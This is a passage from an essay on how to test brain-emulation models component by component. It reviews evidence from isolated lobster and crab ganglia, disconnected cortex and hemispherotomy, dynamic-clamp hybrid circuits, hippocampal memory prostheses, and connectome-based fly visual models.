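If the ganglion stays alive without its modulators, it may start to compensate. *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (Thoby-Brisson and Simmers, 2002) reports that the silent lobster network began to cycle again after three or four days, more slowly than before but in a similar pattern. Shortly after the cut, none of the pyloric neurons examined could produce the voltage oscillations that drive bursts. Days later, the same cells could do so even when isolated from the rest of the network. The chemical synapses between the cells had also weakened by up to half, and several of the electrical currents through their membranes had changed. In *Transition to Endogenous Bursting After Long-Term Decentralization Requires De Novo Transcription*, Thoby-Brisson and Simmers (2000) found that the recovery requires the cells to make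 new RNA from their genes during a critical period.

The rhythm that a ganglion recovers after days in a dish resembles the normal one, but the cells produce it by different means. A model validated against that ganglion could therefore reproduce it perfectly, including its synapses and currents, and still have the wrong circuit for the animal.

Researchers disagree about whether crab ganglia recover in this way. Hamood and colleagues recorded 19 ganglia continuously for six days after the cut, alongside nine with the nerve intact, and found no overall recovery in the rhythm's speed or phase. They suggest several reasons why earlier researchers might have seen a recovery. For instance, changing the salt water once a day sped up the rhythm for hours, so someone who recorded shortly afterwards could mistake the effect for recovery.

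More-Potdar and Golowasch disagree. In six ganglia kept at 12 °C, phases returned nearly to normal within 24 hours and frequency partly recovered. But in their larger temperature experiment, the average frequency at 12 °C was only 0.48 cycles per second a day after the cut, while ganglia with intact nerves had slowed from 1.34 to 0.92 by then. Hamood and colleagues measured a frequency close to 0.48 half an hour after cutting, so the two laboratories' results differ less on frequency than their titles suggest, though they do differ on phase. Both laboratories bought their crabs from seafood dealers, and Hamood and colleagues warn that wild-caught animals may vary from year to year.

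### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Even if a model reproduces the pyloric rhythm, that may reveal little about its workings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit, reduced to three model cells, with different synapse strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

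In later models too, very different parameter settings can produce similar activity. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits whose cells all started and stopped firing in the same order and with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of the values that the search allowed. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a pyloric model with 31 parameters. An exhaustive search of these is impossible, because trying just five values of each would take about 5 × 10^21 simulations. The method instead trains a neural network to estimate which combinations are consistent with the data. Very different settings again fit the same recordings.

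By the 2008 roadmap's definitions, a matching rhythm is evidence of a simulation but only weak evidence of an emulation. The difference matters when something disturbs the circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* tested 100 pyloric models with different parameters but similar rhythms, altering each one to see how much change it could tolerate. The models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their cells' membrane properties. A validator could therefore pay most attention to the membrane properties, where a mistake is more likely to spoil the rhythm.

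Living ganglia also differ more from one another once the modulators are gone. In data from Hamood and colleagues, the standard deviation of frequency was 24 percent of the average before the cut and 58 percent afterwards. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that in 141 ganglia without modulatory input, about 30 percent of the recorded activity fell outside the range of regular rhythms. Adding modulators seems to reduce these differences. According to *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, several modulators acting together at moderate concentrations made the circuits of different animals behave more alike.

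Modulators may therefore be hiding differences between circuits, and removing them can expose those differences. This advantage of isolated tests is missing from the engineering argument. Pushing a circuit into an abnormal state can make a test more useful, provided the model has to reproduce both that state and the normal one.

Changing the temperature is another way to disturb a circuit, but it may be a less decisive test. More-Potdar and Golowasch measured how much each phase varied between 9 and 30 °C. The variation rose soon after the cut, and a day later it had returned to normal for two of the three phases. Between 9 and 18 °C, it returned to normal for all three. They also cite Alonso and Marder (2020), who found that several combinations of membrane currents kept a model's phases steady as the temperature changed. Warming a circuit will therefore rule out some wrong models but not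 others.

### Cortex without its inputs

The stomatogastric ganglion generates its own rhythm and needs outside input mainly to adjust it. Cortical neurons receive a constant barrage of excitatory and inhibitory signals, many of them from far away. Much of what biologists know about the electrical properties of these cells comes from slices, thin pieces of living cortex in a dish, where the barrage is mostly absent.

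The barrage of background input changes how a neuron responds to any further input. Active synapses open channels in the membrane, and current leaks out through them. *Membrane Properties and the Balance between Excitation and Inhibition Control Gamma-Frequency Oscillations* cites measurements in which background input reduced the resistance and time constant of cortical cells by 50 to 80 percent. Voltage change equals current times resistance, so a current that moves the voltage by 10 millivolts in a slice would move it by 2 to 5 millivolts in the intact brain.

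The time constant sets how long an input's effect on the neuron lasts. If it were 20 milliseconds in the slice, about 47 percent of the effect would remain after 15 milliseconds, and a second input could add to it. If it were reduced to between 4 and 10 milliseconds in the brain, only 2 to 22 percent would remain. A neuron that adds up inputs over a fairly long window in the slice would therefore respond mainly to inputs that arrive together when it is in the brain.

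Researchers can imitate the missing barrage of inputs by adding conductance to the cells. In a simulation from the same work on gamma oscillations, adding enough background conductance to cut the model cells' resistance by about 65 percent sped up the network's rhythm and brought it closer to the frequencies that experimenters record in cortex. In real slices, researchers can inject an artificial conductance through an electrode. *Cellular and Network Contributions to Excitability of Layer 5 Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons* argues that this acts at only one point of the cell, whereas real inputs arrive all over its branches.

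Evidence also suggests that the barrage doesn't account for the whole difference. In the experiments reported in *Differences in the Electrophysiological Properties of Mouse Somatosensory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, raising the conductance of neurons in mouse slices to the level measured at rest in living mice did not make them behave like neurons in the animal. Their spikes still had a different shape, and their firing responded differently to input. If that is right, the slice neurons themselves have different properties, perhaps because of missing modulators or the slicing itself. A modeller who takes cell parameters from slices would then carry the error into a model of the intact brain, even if every input is correct.

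Larger pieces of cortex generate activity without any outside input. In *Origin of Slow Cortical Oscillations in Deafferented Cortical Slabs*, Timofeev, Grenier and colleagues (2000) cut slabs of cortex free from their surroundings in 29 anaesthetised cats but left the slabs in the brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres produced bursts of activity separated by long silences. In an isolated piece of 30 by 20 millimetres, the bursts came more often and more regularly, approaching the slow oscillation of intact cortex in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

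Their explanation is that a burst starts by chance in a single neuron and spreads, so a larger piece has more places where one can begin. If each square millimetre started a burst every 30 minutes on average, the small slab, with 60 square millimetres, would burst about every 30 seconds, and the large piece, with 600, about every 3 seconds. The result of an isolated test therefore depends partly on the amount of tissue. A model with fewer neurons than the tissue could produce silences of the wrong length between bursts even if every model neuron was accurate.

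This slow pattern is very different from waking activity. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response in severe brain injury* gives typical values for the two extremes. Neurons in a slab rest near −70 millivolts, and the main rhythm is about 1 cycle per second. In intact, waking cortex, neurons sit between −65 and −55 millivolts, and the main rhythm is 8 to 12 cycles per second. The waking cells are closer to the threshold for firing, so a small input is more likely to make them fire.

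### A disconnected hemisphere in an awake child

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by disconnecting a whole hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. It can survive there for years without receiving sensory input or controlling movement, while the child relies on the other hemisphere.

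*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared scalp recordings from ten such children while they were awake, before surgery and between 6 and 36 months after it. After surgery, the disconnected cortex produced prominent slow waves, at less than two cycles per second. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply signal strength falls from low to high frequencies, a useful marker of sleep and anaesthesia. Compared with 44 healthy children, the disconnected side was in the range of deep sleep on this measure, and the other side was in the range of wakefulness.

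Activity in the disconnected cortex differed from natural sleep. The slow waves were smaller and longer, and there were no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus. The tissue was diseased before the operation, and by the same measure its activity was already slightly slowed. But the large change came after surgery, in all ten children.

These children, together with other evidence, help to separate the influences that a slab or slice removes all at once.

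| Condition | Thalamic input | Input from the opposite hemisphere | Brainstem modulators | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected hemisphere, awake child | Absent | Absent | Absent | Slow waves |
| Remaining hemisphere, same child | Present | Absent | Present | Waking activity |
| Cortex of a cat with part of the thalamus inactivated | Absent | Present | Mostly present | Slow and fast rhythms shrink, then slow ones largely return |
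| Ordinary deep sleep | Present | Present | Reduced | Slow waves |

The remaining hemisphere also lost input from the opposite hemisphere but did not slow down significantly, so that loss alone is not enough to cause the slow waves. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* supports this, since patients whose surgeons had cut only the connection between the hemispheres did not start to sleep with one hemisphere at a time. Lemieux, Chen and colleagues (2014) reported the cat experiment in *The Impact of Cortical Deafferentation on the Neocortical Slow Oscillation*. About 30 hours after they inactivated the thalamus, the slow oscillation had nearly recovered but faster activity had not, which suggests that cortex can replace thalamic input for the slow oscillation but not for faster activity. In ordinary sleep the wiring is intact and, as Colombo and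 colleagues explain, reduced modulation from the brainstem causes the slow waves.

Surgery removes the thalamic input and the modulators together, so nobody can tell from these children how much each contributes. Still, the example of sleep suggests that a cortical model may need more than realistic spikes from the thalamus. Without the effects of the waking brain's modulators, the model might respond to those spikes as sleeping cortex would.

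The choice of measurement also matters. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and found that the disconnected hemispheres of two children still had organised networks of regions whose activity rose and fell together. Colombo and colleagues note that such networks also persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. A validator who compared a model with a brain only on these networks might not notice that only one was in a waking state.

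The disconnected hemisphere also bears on the welfare case for starting with parts. Colombo and colleagues tentatively conclude that its slow waves point to absent or reduced awareness. They add that people sometimes report dreams from deep sleep, and that people with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. If the conclusion is right, even half a human cortex may feel little or nothing once it is cut off, which would ease welfare concerns about running isolated emulations. But a cortex producing these slow waves is not in the waking state that researchers most want to check. Giving an emulated cortex the inputs and modulators it needs for that state would make the test more relevant, but would also weaken the reason for thinking the test harmless.

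### Movement signals in visual cortex

Recordings from mice show that activity in visual cortex follows the animal's movements and level of arousal as well as what it sees, so controlling what the animal sees may not be enough to test visual cortex separately. According to *Pan-cortical 2-photon mesoscopic imaging and neurobehavioral alignment in awake, behaving mice*, movement and arousal account for a significant share of the variation in neural activity across the whole cortex, during both trained tasks and spontaneous behaviour.

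Such signals can mislead experimenters. When mice hear sounds, activity in their visual cortex that looks like a response to auditory input seems to come from small body movements that the sounds provoke. *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex* reports that the activity closely followed these movements, with a correlation of 0.75 across time and sounds. The movements preceded the activity by about 28 milliseconds, and the neurons also followed movements when there was no sound. A model of visual cortex with an added auditory input might reproduce the response to sounds but be wrong about its cause.

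The available estimates of how much isolation removes are hard to interpret. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* combines what the animal saw, what it did and the internal state of its brain in one statistical model. Together, these accounted for 27 percent of the variation in single neurons and 53 percent of the variation in the average activity of a population. Some of the remaining 73 percent in single neurons comes from the cells' own randomness, which largely cancels out in an average, so not all of it is missing input. The 27 percent includes the effect of the visual stimulus, which a driven test would supply.

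The error from leaving out the movement signal also depends on how that signal combines with the visual one. If movement adds a fixed amount to a neuron's firing, a model without it will get the total firing wrong but will still correctly predict how much a picture changes it. The model will get both wrong if movement multiplies the visual response. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* examined fidgets, which are brief movements similar to a startle. Forty-seven percent of the neurons in mouse visual areas were active along with fidgets, but the fidgets did not change how the neurons responded to images. For this kind of movement at least, an experimenter could test a model's visual responses without supplying the movement signal.

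Visual cortex may be easier to validate on its own in primates than in mice. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* applied the same kind of analysis to macaques and found that face and body movements accounted for very little of the variation in three early stages of visual cortex. Movements seemed to matter more when the analysis did not control for what reached the retina, presumably because a monkey that moves its eyes changes what it sees. An experimenter can give a model those changes by tracking the eyes and correcting the image. Mouse visual cortex seems to need additional input from the rest of the brain, so a test that works for one species may not work for the other.

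### Should a model reproduce the isolated state too?

A defender of isolated tests could accept all these findings and still argue that isolated tissue is a legitimate target. The strict definition of emulation covers every input, including no input at all, so a good model should produce normal activity when it is connected and the same abnormal activity as the living tissue when it is cut off.

The crab's pyloric circuit could provide a demanding test. In one comparison of 100 pyloric models, every cell has a current that represents the effect of modulators. A validator could adjust such a model until it ran at 1.2 cycles per second with steady phases, then set the modulatory current to zero and change nothing else. The model should slow to about half that speed, and its phases should start to depend on frequency. A model of one particular crab should also predict whether that animal's ganglion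 is among the few that stop. Frequency with the nerve intact accounts for only 17 percent of the variation in frequency without it, so matching the animal in both conditions is much better evidence than matching it in only one.

At least one cortical model followed a similar order. *Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model* first checked that its cortical network could generate slow oscillations without a thalamus and that its single thalamic neurons could produce the rhythms that biologists see in a dish, and then joined the two. Testing the parts first is a sensible way to catch errors. But this was an easy case, because the joined model was meant to reproduce sleep, and isolated cortex already does something like sleep by itself. It doesn't establish that the same order would work for a waking brain.

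For cortex in general, reproducing the isolated state may be too easy a test. *Up and Down States During Slow Oscillations in Slow-Wave Sleep* describes the slow oscillation as a default pattern that cortex tends towards whenever it is disconnected. Isolation seems to make different pieces of cortex more alike, whereas removing modulators makes crab circuits more different from one another. If nearly any network with roughly the right excitation and inhibition can produce slow waves, matching them is little better evidence for an emulation than matching silence. Testing finer details would help, such as how the silent periods shorten as the piece gets larger, which Timofeev and colleagues predicted with a mathematical model.

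The reply also depends on the tissue remaining the same component after the cut. In the lobster, the tissue changes over days, as its synapses weaken and its cells begin to burst on their own. Cortex can change within hours. *Age dependency of trauma-induced neocortical epileptogenesis* describes experiments on anaesthetised cats in which cutting most of the fibres beneath a patch of cortex led, three or four hours later, to seizure-like discharges in 70 percent of the animals. A model with fixed parameters should not reproduce those discharges. The modeller would have to either add the biology of injury, which the intact emulation does not need, or treat the mismatch as uninformative.

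Experimenters can reduce this problem by testing early and by blocking nerves chemically instead of cutting them. Hamood and colleagues sometimes blocked the crab's nerve with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops spikes from travelling along it, and saw the same slowing as when they cut it. Experimenters can also make the isolation less complete by adding modulators to the dish. More-Potdar and Golowasch cite experiments in which this restored the pyloric rhythm's tolerance of temperature changes, so a validator could compare model and tissue with no modulators, then with one, then with several. That would cover many more values of the term m than a single isolated test. But the experimenter sets the modulator concentrations in the dish, and they don't respond to the circuit's activity. In the animal, the ganglia that supply the modulators also receive signals back from the stomach and its circuits,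 and adding modulators to the dish cannot replace that feedback.

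## Putting a model in place of a living component

A replacement test answers the engineering argument most directly, because living neurons react to the model's mistakes. The experimenter can then measure the deviation after feedback, d in d = e/(1 − g), which a driven test cannot show.

Biologists have connected model neurons to living ones since the early 1990s. Attempts to do this at the scale of a brain region have achieved less than some descriptions suggest.

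### The dynamic clamp

A computer can act on a living neuron by sending electric current into it through a fine electrode. But the current through a real synapse depends on the voltage of the receiving cell, and the current changes that voltage. The dynamic clamp therefore recalculates the current thousands of times per second.

1. An electrode inside the living neuron measures its voltage.
2. A converter turns the voltage into a number and passes it to the computer.
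3. The computer calculates the current that the modelled synapse, ion channel or neuron would send into the cell at that voltage.
4. A second converter turns the result into a real current, which an electrode injects.
5. The neuron's voltage changes, and the cycle starts again.

The system in *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* completed a cycle every 100 microseconds. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so the computer could update the current roughly ten times during each spike.

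For a synapse, the calculation in step 3 is usually I = g × s × (V − E). Here g is the synapse's maximum conductance (not the loop gain), s is the fraction of it that is active, V is the measured voltage and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. Suppose an inhibitory synapse is fully active, with g at 10 nanosiemens and E at −80 millivolts. When the cell is at −60 millivolts, the current is 200 picoamps. If that pulls the cell down to −70 millivolts, the current falls to 100 picoamps. Replaying a recording of the original current would keep injecting 200 picoamps even as the cell's voltage changed.

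The computer can also run an entire model neuron and connect it to a living cell through two artificial synapses, one in each direction, so that each cell's spikes affect the other. Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992), in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, built circuits of this kind and described the method as a way to add "completely known elements" to a living network. Artificial synapses can also connect two living neurons. *Blue plaque review series*, a historical review of the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown's ideas, describes experiments in which two living neurons from a crab's stomach circuit inhibited each other through artificial synapses. Adding one more artificial current to each cell turned the pair into an oscillator.

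To test a model neuron as a replacement, the experimenter must also disable the cell it resembles, which may still be working. For a single connection, the dynamic clamp can itself disable the original. In *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, which used 11 spiny lobsters, the injected current could cancel or even reverse the natural current at the synapse from the lateral pyloric neuron to a pyloric dilator. A validator could cancel a synapse this way, switch on a model of it, and then restore the original to compare the two in the same tissue.

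### Electronic neurons in the stomach circuit

In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) used models in place of whole neurons. They coupled electronic neurons to living ones from the crustacean stomach circuit, and the mixed circuits produced realistic rhythms. The coupling could also make chaotic firing regular. UCSD (1999), the team's university, announced the work as a step towards repairing damaged neurons. Renaud-Le Masson and colleagues had connected artificial and biological neurons seven years earlier, although UCSD described the new work as the first time the two had functioned together in a network.

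The team's electronic neurons were analogue circuits with only a few variables. The designers based them on recordings of single neurons cut off from their synapses. The circuits worked when connected to other cells, which is a small success for validating parts first.

A restored rhythm is weaker evidence that the model was a good copy. A circuit with a few variables can't contain all the currents of a real neuron, so at best it simulates the cell. Since Prinz and colleagues found that very different pyloric circuits produce almost identical rhythms, a substitute might restore the rhythm while being wrong in many other ways. Warming the dish would be a harder test. The living neurons would speed up, but the electronic one would not unless its designers had built in the effect of temperature. Adding a neuromodulator would reveal the same kind of mismatch.

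Other researchers have connected larger pieces of tissue to hardware. Jung, Brauer and Abbas, in *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, linked the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey to a chip that mimics the spinal circuit for rhythmic movement. When signals passed in both directions, the combined system settled into stable oscillations. In another lamprey experiment, researchers connected living tissue to a small mobile robot, worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, and then replaced the tissue completely with hardware that ran the equations, although the body it controlled was still a robot. Serruya (2017), in *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, warns that such equations may fit only the conditions of the original recordings. The robot's behaviour would not reveal this fault as long as the robot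 stayed in familiar surroundings.

### A hybrid thalamus

In the thalamus, relay neurons pass signals from the eye to the cortex. They also excite neurons in the neighbouring reticular nucleus, which inhibit them in return. Le Masson and colleagues rebuilt this loop from living and artificial parts in *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits* (2002). The relay neuron was a living cell in a dish, while the inhibitory neurons and the input from the retina were artificial (*Exploring spike transfer through the thalamus using hybrid artificial-biological neuronal networks*, 2004).

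With this setup, the researchers could set the strength of the inhibitory feedback and compare the spikes arriving from the simulated retina with those leaving the relay neuron. Above a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate and its output stopped following its input, which resembles the way the thalamus cuts the cortex off from the senses during sleep. With weaker feedback, the output followed the input more closely. Noradrenaline, a neuromodulator associated with arousal, also made the output follow the input more closely.

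The oscillation fits the theory, in which strong negative feedback becomes unstable if it arrives late. A test that only played recorded spikes into the artificial inhibitory neuron could not have revealed the oscillation, because it arises only when the two cells are connected in a loop. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can study feedback between a model and living tissue without a model of the whole brain.

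But Le Masson and colleagues wanted to understand how the thalamus controls the flow of signals, not to check how accurate their artificial neurons were. To validate the model, an experimenter would also need to compare the hybrid with the same circuit running on its own inhibitory neurons. Noradrenaline could act on the living relay neuron but not on the simulated inhibitory neurons, so if it also changes inhibitory neurons in an intact brain, an experimenter would have to program that change into the model. Because a replacement test in isolated tissue includes only the feedback loops that the tissue still contains, this experiment also lacked the signals that the cortex normally sends back to the thalamus.

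### How the hippocampal prosthesis predicts spikes

To keep every loop, the model has to replace the component in a living animal. The best-known work of this kind is the hippocampal prosthesis that Theodore Berger and his collaborators have developed. The hippocampus is important for forming new memories. Within it, a region called CA3 sends signals to a region called CA1. If the connection between them were damaged, a device might read the spikes in CA3, calculate how CA1 should respond, and stimulate CA1 accordingly. Song, Harway and colleagues (2014), in *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, define a cortical prosthesis by this two-way connection with the brain. Its input and output both connect to brain tissue, whereas a device for the eye or the arm connects to the outside world at one end.

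The model works roughly as follows. For each CA1 neuron, it adds up three quantities at every time step:

w(t) = s(t) + a(t) + n(t)

The term s is the combined effect of recent spikes in CA3, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, and n is random noise. When w passes a threshold, the model predicts a spike. The model is nonlinear because two CA3 spikes close together may have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers fit the strengths of these effects to recordings of both regions, and set most possible connections to zero to leave fewer numbers to estimate.

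*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a recent review, reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 spikes in held-out recordings from eight patients with epilepsy. It is reasonable to require the model to pass this driven test before anyone connects it to a brain.

The model contains no ion channels or individual synapses, but that doesn't rule it out as a component, since the substitution argument requires only a simulation of each part. More seriously, it leaves out inputs. *Advances in neuroprostheses* notes that CA1 combines signals from CA3 with others from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. If the entorhinal cortex excites both CA3 and CA1, the whole effect on CA1 may appear in the model to come from CA3. The model's predictions may then fail if the injury that the prosthesis is meant to treat separates the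 two inputs.

### Rats with a blocked hippocampus

Berger, Hampson and colleagues tested the approach in rats in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011). The rats had to remember which of two levers they had just seen and choose the other one after a delay. Stimulating the hippocampus with patterns derived from the model improved performance in normal rats and restored it in rats given a drug that disrupted hippocampal activity by blocking synaptic transmission.

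*Memory Prosthesis*, a review, describes this experiment as an artificial bridge between CA3 and CA1, with a success rate of over 90 percent for rats with the device and below 50 percent for those without it. The original paper doesn't support this description. The rats received patterns that the model had linked to successful trials. A bridge would have read each new burst of CA3 activity and supplied the CA1 activity that the drug had removed, which would have tested whether the device could replace the brain pathway.

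A replacement has to compute its output y from the current input u. A device that delivers a stored pattern sends a useful signal into the brain, but much of the input-output rule that a validator wants to check goes unused.

In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) improved rats' memory by stimulating their hippocampi with patterns from other rats that had training the recipients lacked. The recipients' hippocampi had never produced those patterns, so better memory is poor evidence that a model reproduces the particular circuit it stimulates.

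### Stimulation in patients

The human studies recruited people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues recorded CA3 and CA1 while patients looked at an image and then picked it out from several others after a delay. They fitted the model to each patient's recordings and later stimulated CA1 while the patient looked at new images. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), eight patients received the stimulation. Short-term memory improved by 37 percent, and memory for images after delays of up to 75 minutes improved by 35 percent.

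These are relative gains. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the underlying scores for patients from the same pool. Four patients with no history of head injury, who received patterns from the CA3-to-CA1 model, scored 66.0 percent without stimulation and 89.7 percent with it, a relative gain of 36 percent. With random patterns they scored 67.5 percent. The pattern therefore seems to matter, not just the electricity, although four patients are very few and random pulses are a weak comparison. Comparing the model with a simpler or deliberately faulty one would better test whether it is accurate.

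Accounts differ on whether the model was running during the 2018 experiment. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center wrote that the team "played back" a code obtained from earlier recordings. A later paper from the same group (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 stimulation as closed-loop, with the model calculating patterns in real time. In either case, CA1 still had its natural inputs, and the device added to them. Hampson described the stimulation as a boost to the patients' own memory and "not as a replacement".

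The 2024 experiment was even less of a replacement. Its 14 patients received fixed stimulation patterns, which the researchers had worked out in advance for five categories of image, such as animals or tools. The stimulation sometimes used the pattern for the category on the screen and sometimes the pattern for a different one. The researchers then checked each combination of patient and category for a significant change in later recognition.

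| Pattern delivered | Combinations tested | Memory better | Memory worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the image | 67 | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Different category | 67 | 7 | 9 | 51 |

If the patterns had carried the content of particular memories, the correct ones should have helped much more often than the wrong ones. The correct patterns helped only slightly more often, and the wrong patterns changed memory slightly more often overall. All nine improvements with the correct pattern occurred in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Roeder and colleagues take this as a sign of who might benefit, and acknowledge that the patterns were less specific than they had intended.

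The data are too limited to settle much. On average, each patient saw only six or seven images per category with the correct stimulation. The researchers estimated that each comparison had about 10 percent statistical power, so a real effect would usually have gone undetected. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would also produce about three significant results in 67 comparisons. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, also a recent review, still calls work on memory prostheses "largely exploratory".

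In a stricter test, experimenters would block the pathway from CA3 to CA1, let the model read CA3 and drive CA1 continuously, and compare the result with the natural pathway. They would also need to repeat the test with a model they had deliberately made worse. If the animal remembered equally well with both models, its memory would not be a sensitive measure of fidelity.

### Too few connections to the brain

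Even with a perfect model, that experiment would be difficult with present equipment. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* explains that the dynamic clamp is limited to one or a few living neurons because it needs electrodes inside the cells. Serruya says that electrodes outside the cells can record from tens to hundreds of neurons over long periods, though the signals fade. These electrodes also stimulate less precisely, because the current spreads to neighbouring cells and passing fibres.

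In the 2024 experiment, at most 16 channels could deliver pulses, and each channel had to wait at least 50 milliseconds between them. CA1 contains millions of neurons, some of which fire bursts of spikes only a few milliseconds apart, so even a model that predicted every spike correctly could not have delivered them all through these channels. A replacement test might therefore fail because of the electrodes rather than the model. If the test succeeds, it may show only that the brain needs much less than CA1's full output for the task.

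Serruya suggests that a useful link between a brain and an emulation might need only a few hundred to tens of thousands of neurons, with spikes counted in windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds. That may be enough to help a patient, but each window is at least 500 times as long as a dynamic clamp cycle, and counting the spikes loses their order within the window. The lost timing detail matters less if London and colleagues are right that cortex carries information mainly in firing rates.

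The model also has to run as fast as the living tissue. Serruya cites a simulation of 22 million neurons in which one second of activity took a supercomputer more than an hour, so it ran over 3,600 times too slowly to exchange signals with a brain. Computers have improved since then, but a detailed emulation will always have to run in real time in a replacement test, while in a driven test it can run more slowly.

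Chemical signals are another gap, though it can be partly closed. Chamorro, Muñiz and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization of the Dynamic Clamp Concept in Neurophysiology and Behavior*, extended the closed loop to equipment that injects tiny amounts of a drug in response to events in the experiment. A model could in principle release a modulator this way as well as sending spikes. To receive modulators, it would need sensors for each relevant chemical and equations for its effects. Neuromodulators often act over seconds, so the equipment could be far slower than a dynamic clamp. But an injector releases the chemical at one point, while real fibres release it throughout the tissue.

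### When the brain adapts to the model

A living brain can also learn to work with a poor substitute. People with cochlear implants, which replace the ear's normal signals with a crude electrical version, often understand speech much better after months of practice, even though the implant is no better a model of the ear than before. Brent Roeder, who works on the hippocampal prosthesis, told Physics World (*Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory*) that most brain interfaces "have relied on the brain figuring out how to deal with input". His group wants its device to match the brain instead.

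Adaptation helps a patient, but in a validation it hides errors and makes the results for separate parts hard to combine. Suppose a model of region A sends 10 percent too few spikes, and over several weeks the living region B becomes more sensitive and makes up the difference. The animal behaves normally, so the model of A passes. Researchers then replace B with a model based on recordings from before the first swap. That model lacks the extra sensitivity, so it doesn't make up for the missing spikes. If they base the model of B on later recordings, the two models will work together, but neither will match its region in a normal brain.

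Negative feedback also reduces a model's error, without any learning. This is less of a problem for validation, because an accurate model of the rest of the brain would supply the same correction. A model of the original brain would not include learned changes, however, unless it also reproduced the plasticity and had the same time to adapt.

Experimenters can check for adaptation in three ways. They can test performance as soon as they switch the model on, before the tissue has time to change much. They can keep the model fixed for days, and if performance improves, the living brain must be changing. They can also reconnect the original component, which should perform worse than before if the rest of the brain has adjusted to the substitute. All three tests require an animal or patient in whom the switch is reversible.

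Researchers can also run the model alongside the living component before the switch, giving it the same live inputs but no influence on the brain, and compare the two outputs. This measures the model's error, e, while the tissue is still normal. They can then replace the component with the model, measure the deviation d, and estimate the loop gain as g = 1 − e/d. The estimate assumes small errors and is limited by the quality of the electrodes, but researchers could use it to work out how accurate the next version of the model needs to be.

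## Simulated circuits that predict recordings from intact animals

If the engineering argument is right, a model of one region run without the rest of the brain should predict recordings from intact animals poorly. Since 2024, several teams have built such models from connectomes, and some of their predictions have been surprisingly good. Most of the tests are driven tests, which give the model an input, such as a moving image, and compare its response with recordings from living animals in a similar situation. The model doesn't have to be connected to the animal, so it can be far larger than a replacement test allows.

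### Motion detection in the fly

The optic lobe of a fruit fly processes signals from the eye before they reach the central brain, much as the retina does in mammals. It consists of several hundred nearly identical columns, one for each facet of the eye. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 of its cell types. They combined partial wiring maps into one typical pattern and repeated it across 721 columns, for a total of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

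Each model neuron has a voltage V that follows a simple rule:

τ × dV/dt = −V + V_rest + (sum of synaptic inputs) + (light, for photoreceptors only)

Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest, at a speed that depends on the time constant τ. Each synaptic input equals α × σ × N × f(V_sender). N is the number of synapses between the two cells and comes from the connectome. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses. The function f is zero until the sending cell's voltage passes a threshold, then rises linearly. The remaining unknowns are τ, V_rest and α, the strength of a single synapse.

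All cells of one type share the same parameter values, so the model has 734 free parameters. A network of the same size with unknown wiring would have about 2.2 billion.

Lappalainen and colleagues set these 734 numbers by training the model to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from an animated film, without fitting them to neural recordings. A small second network, the decoder, turned the model neurons' activity into an estimate of speed and direction. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated fly circuit had to compare the present image with earlier ones. The researchers trained 50 models, which had the same wiring but ended up with different parameter values.

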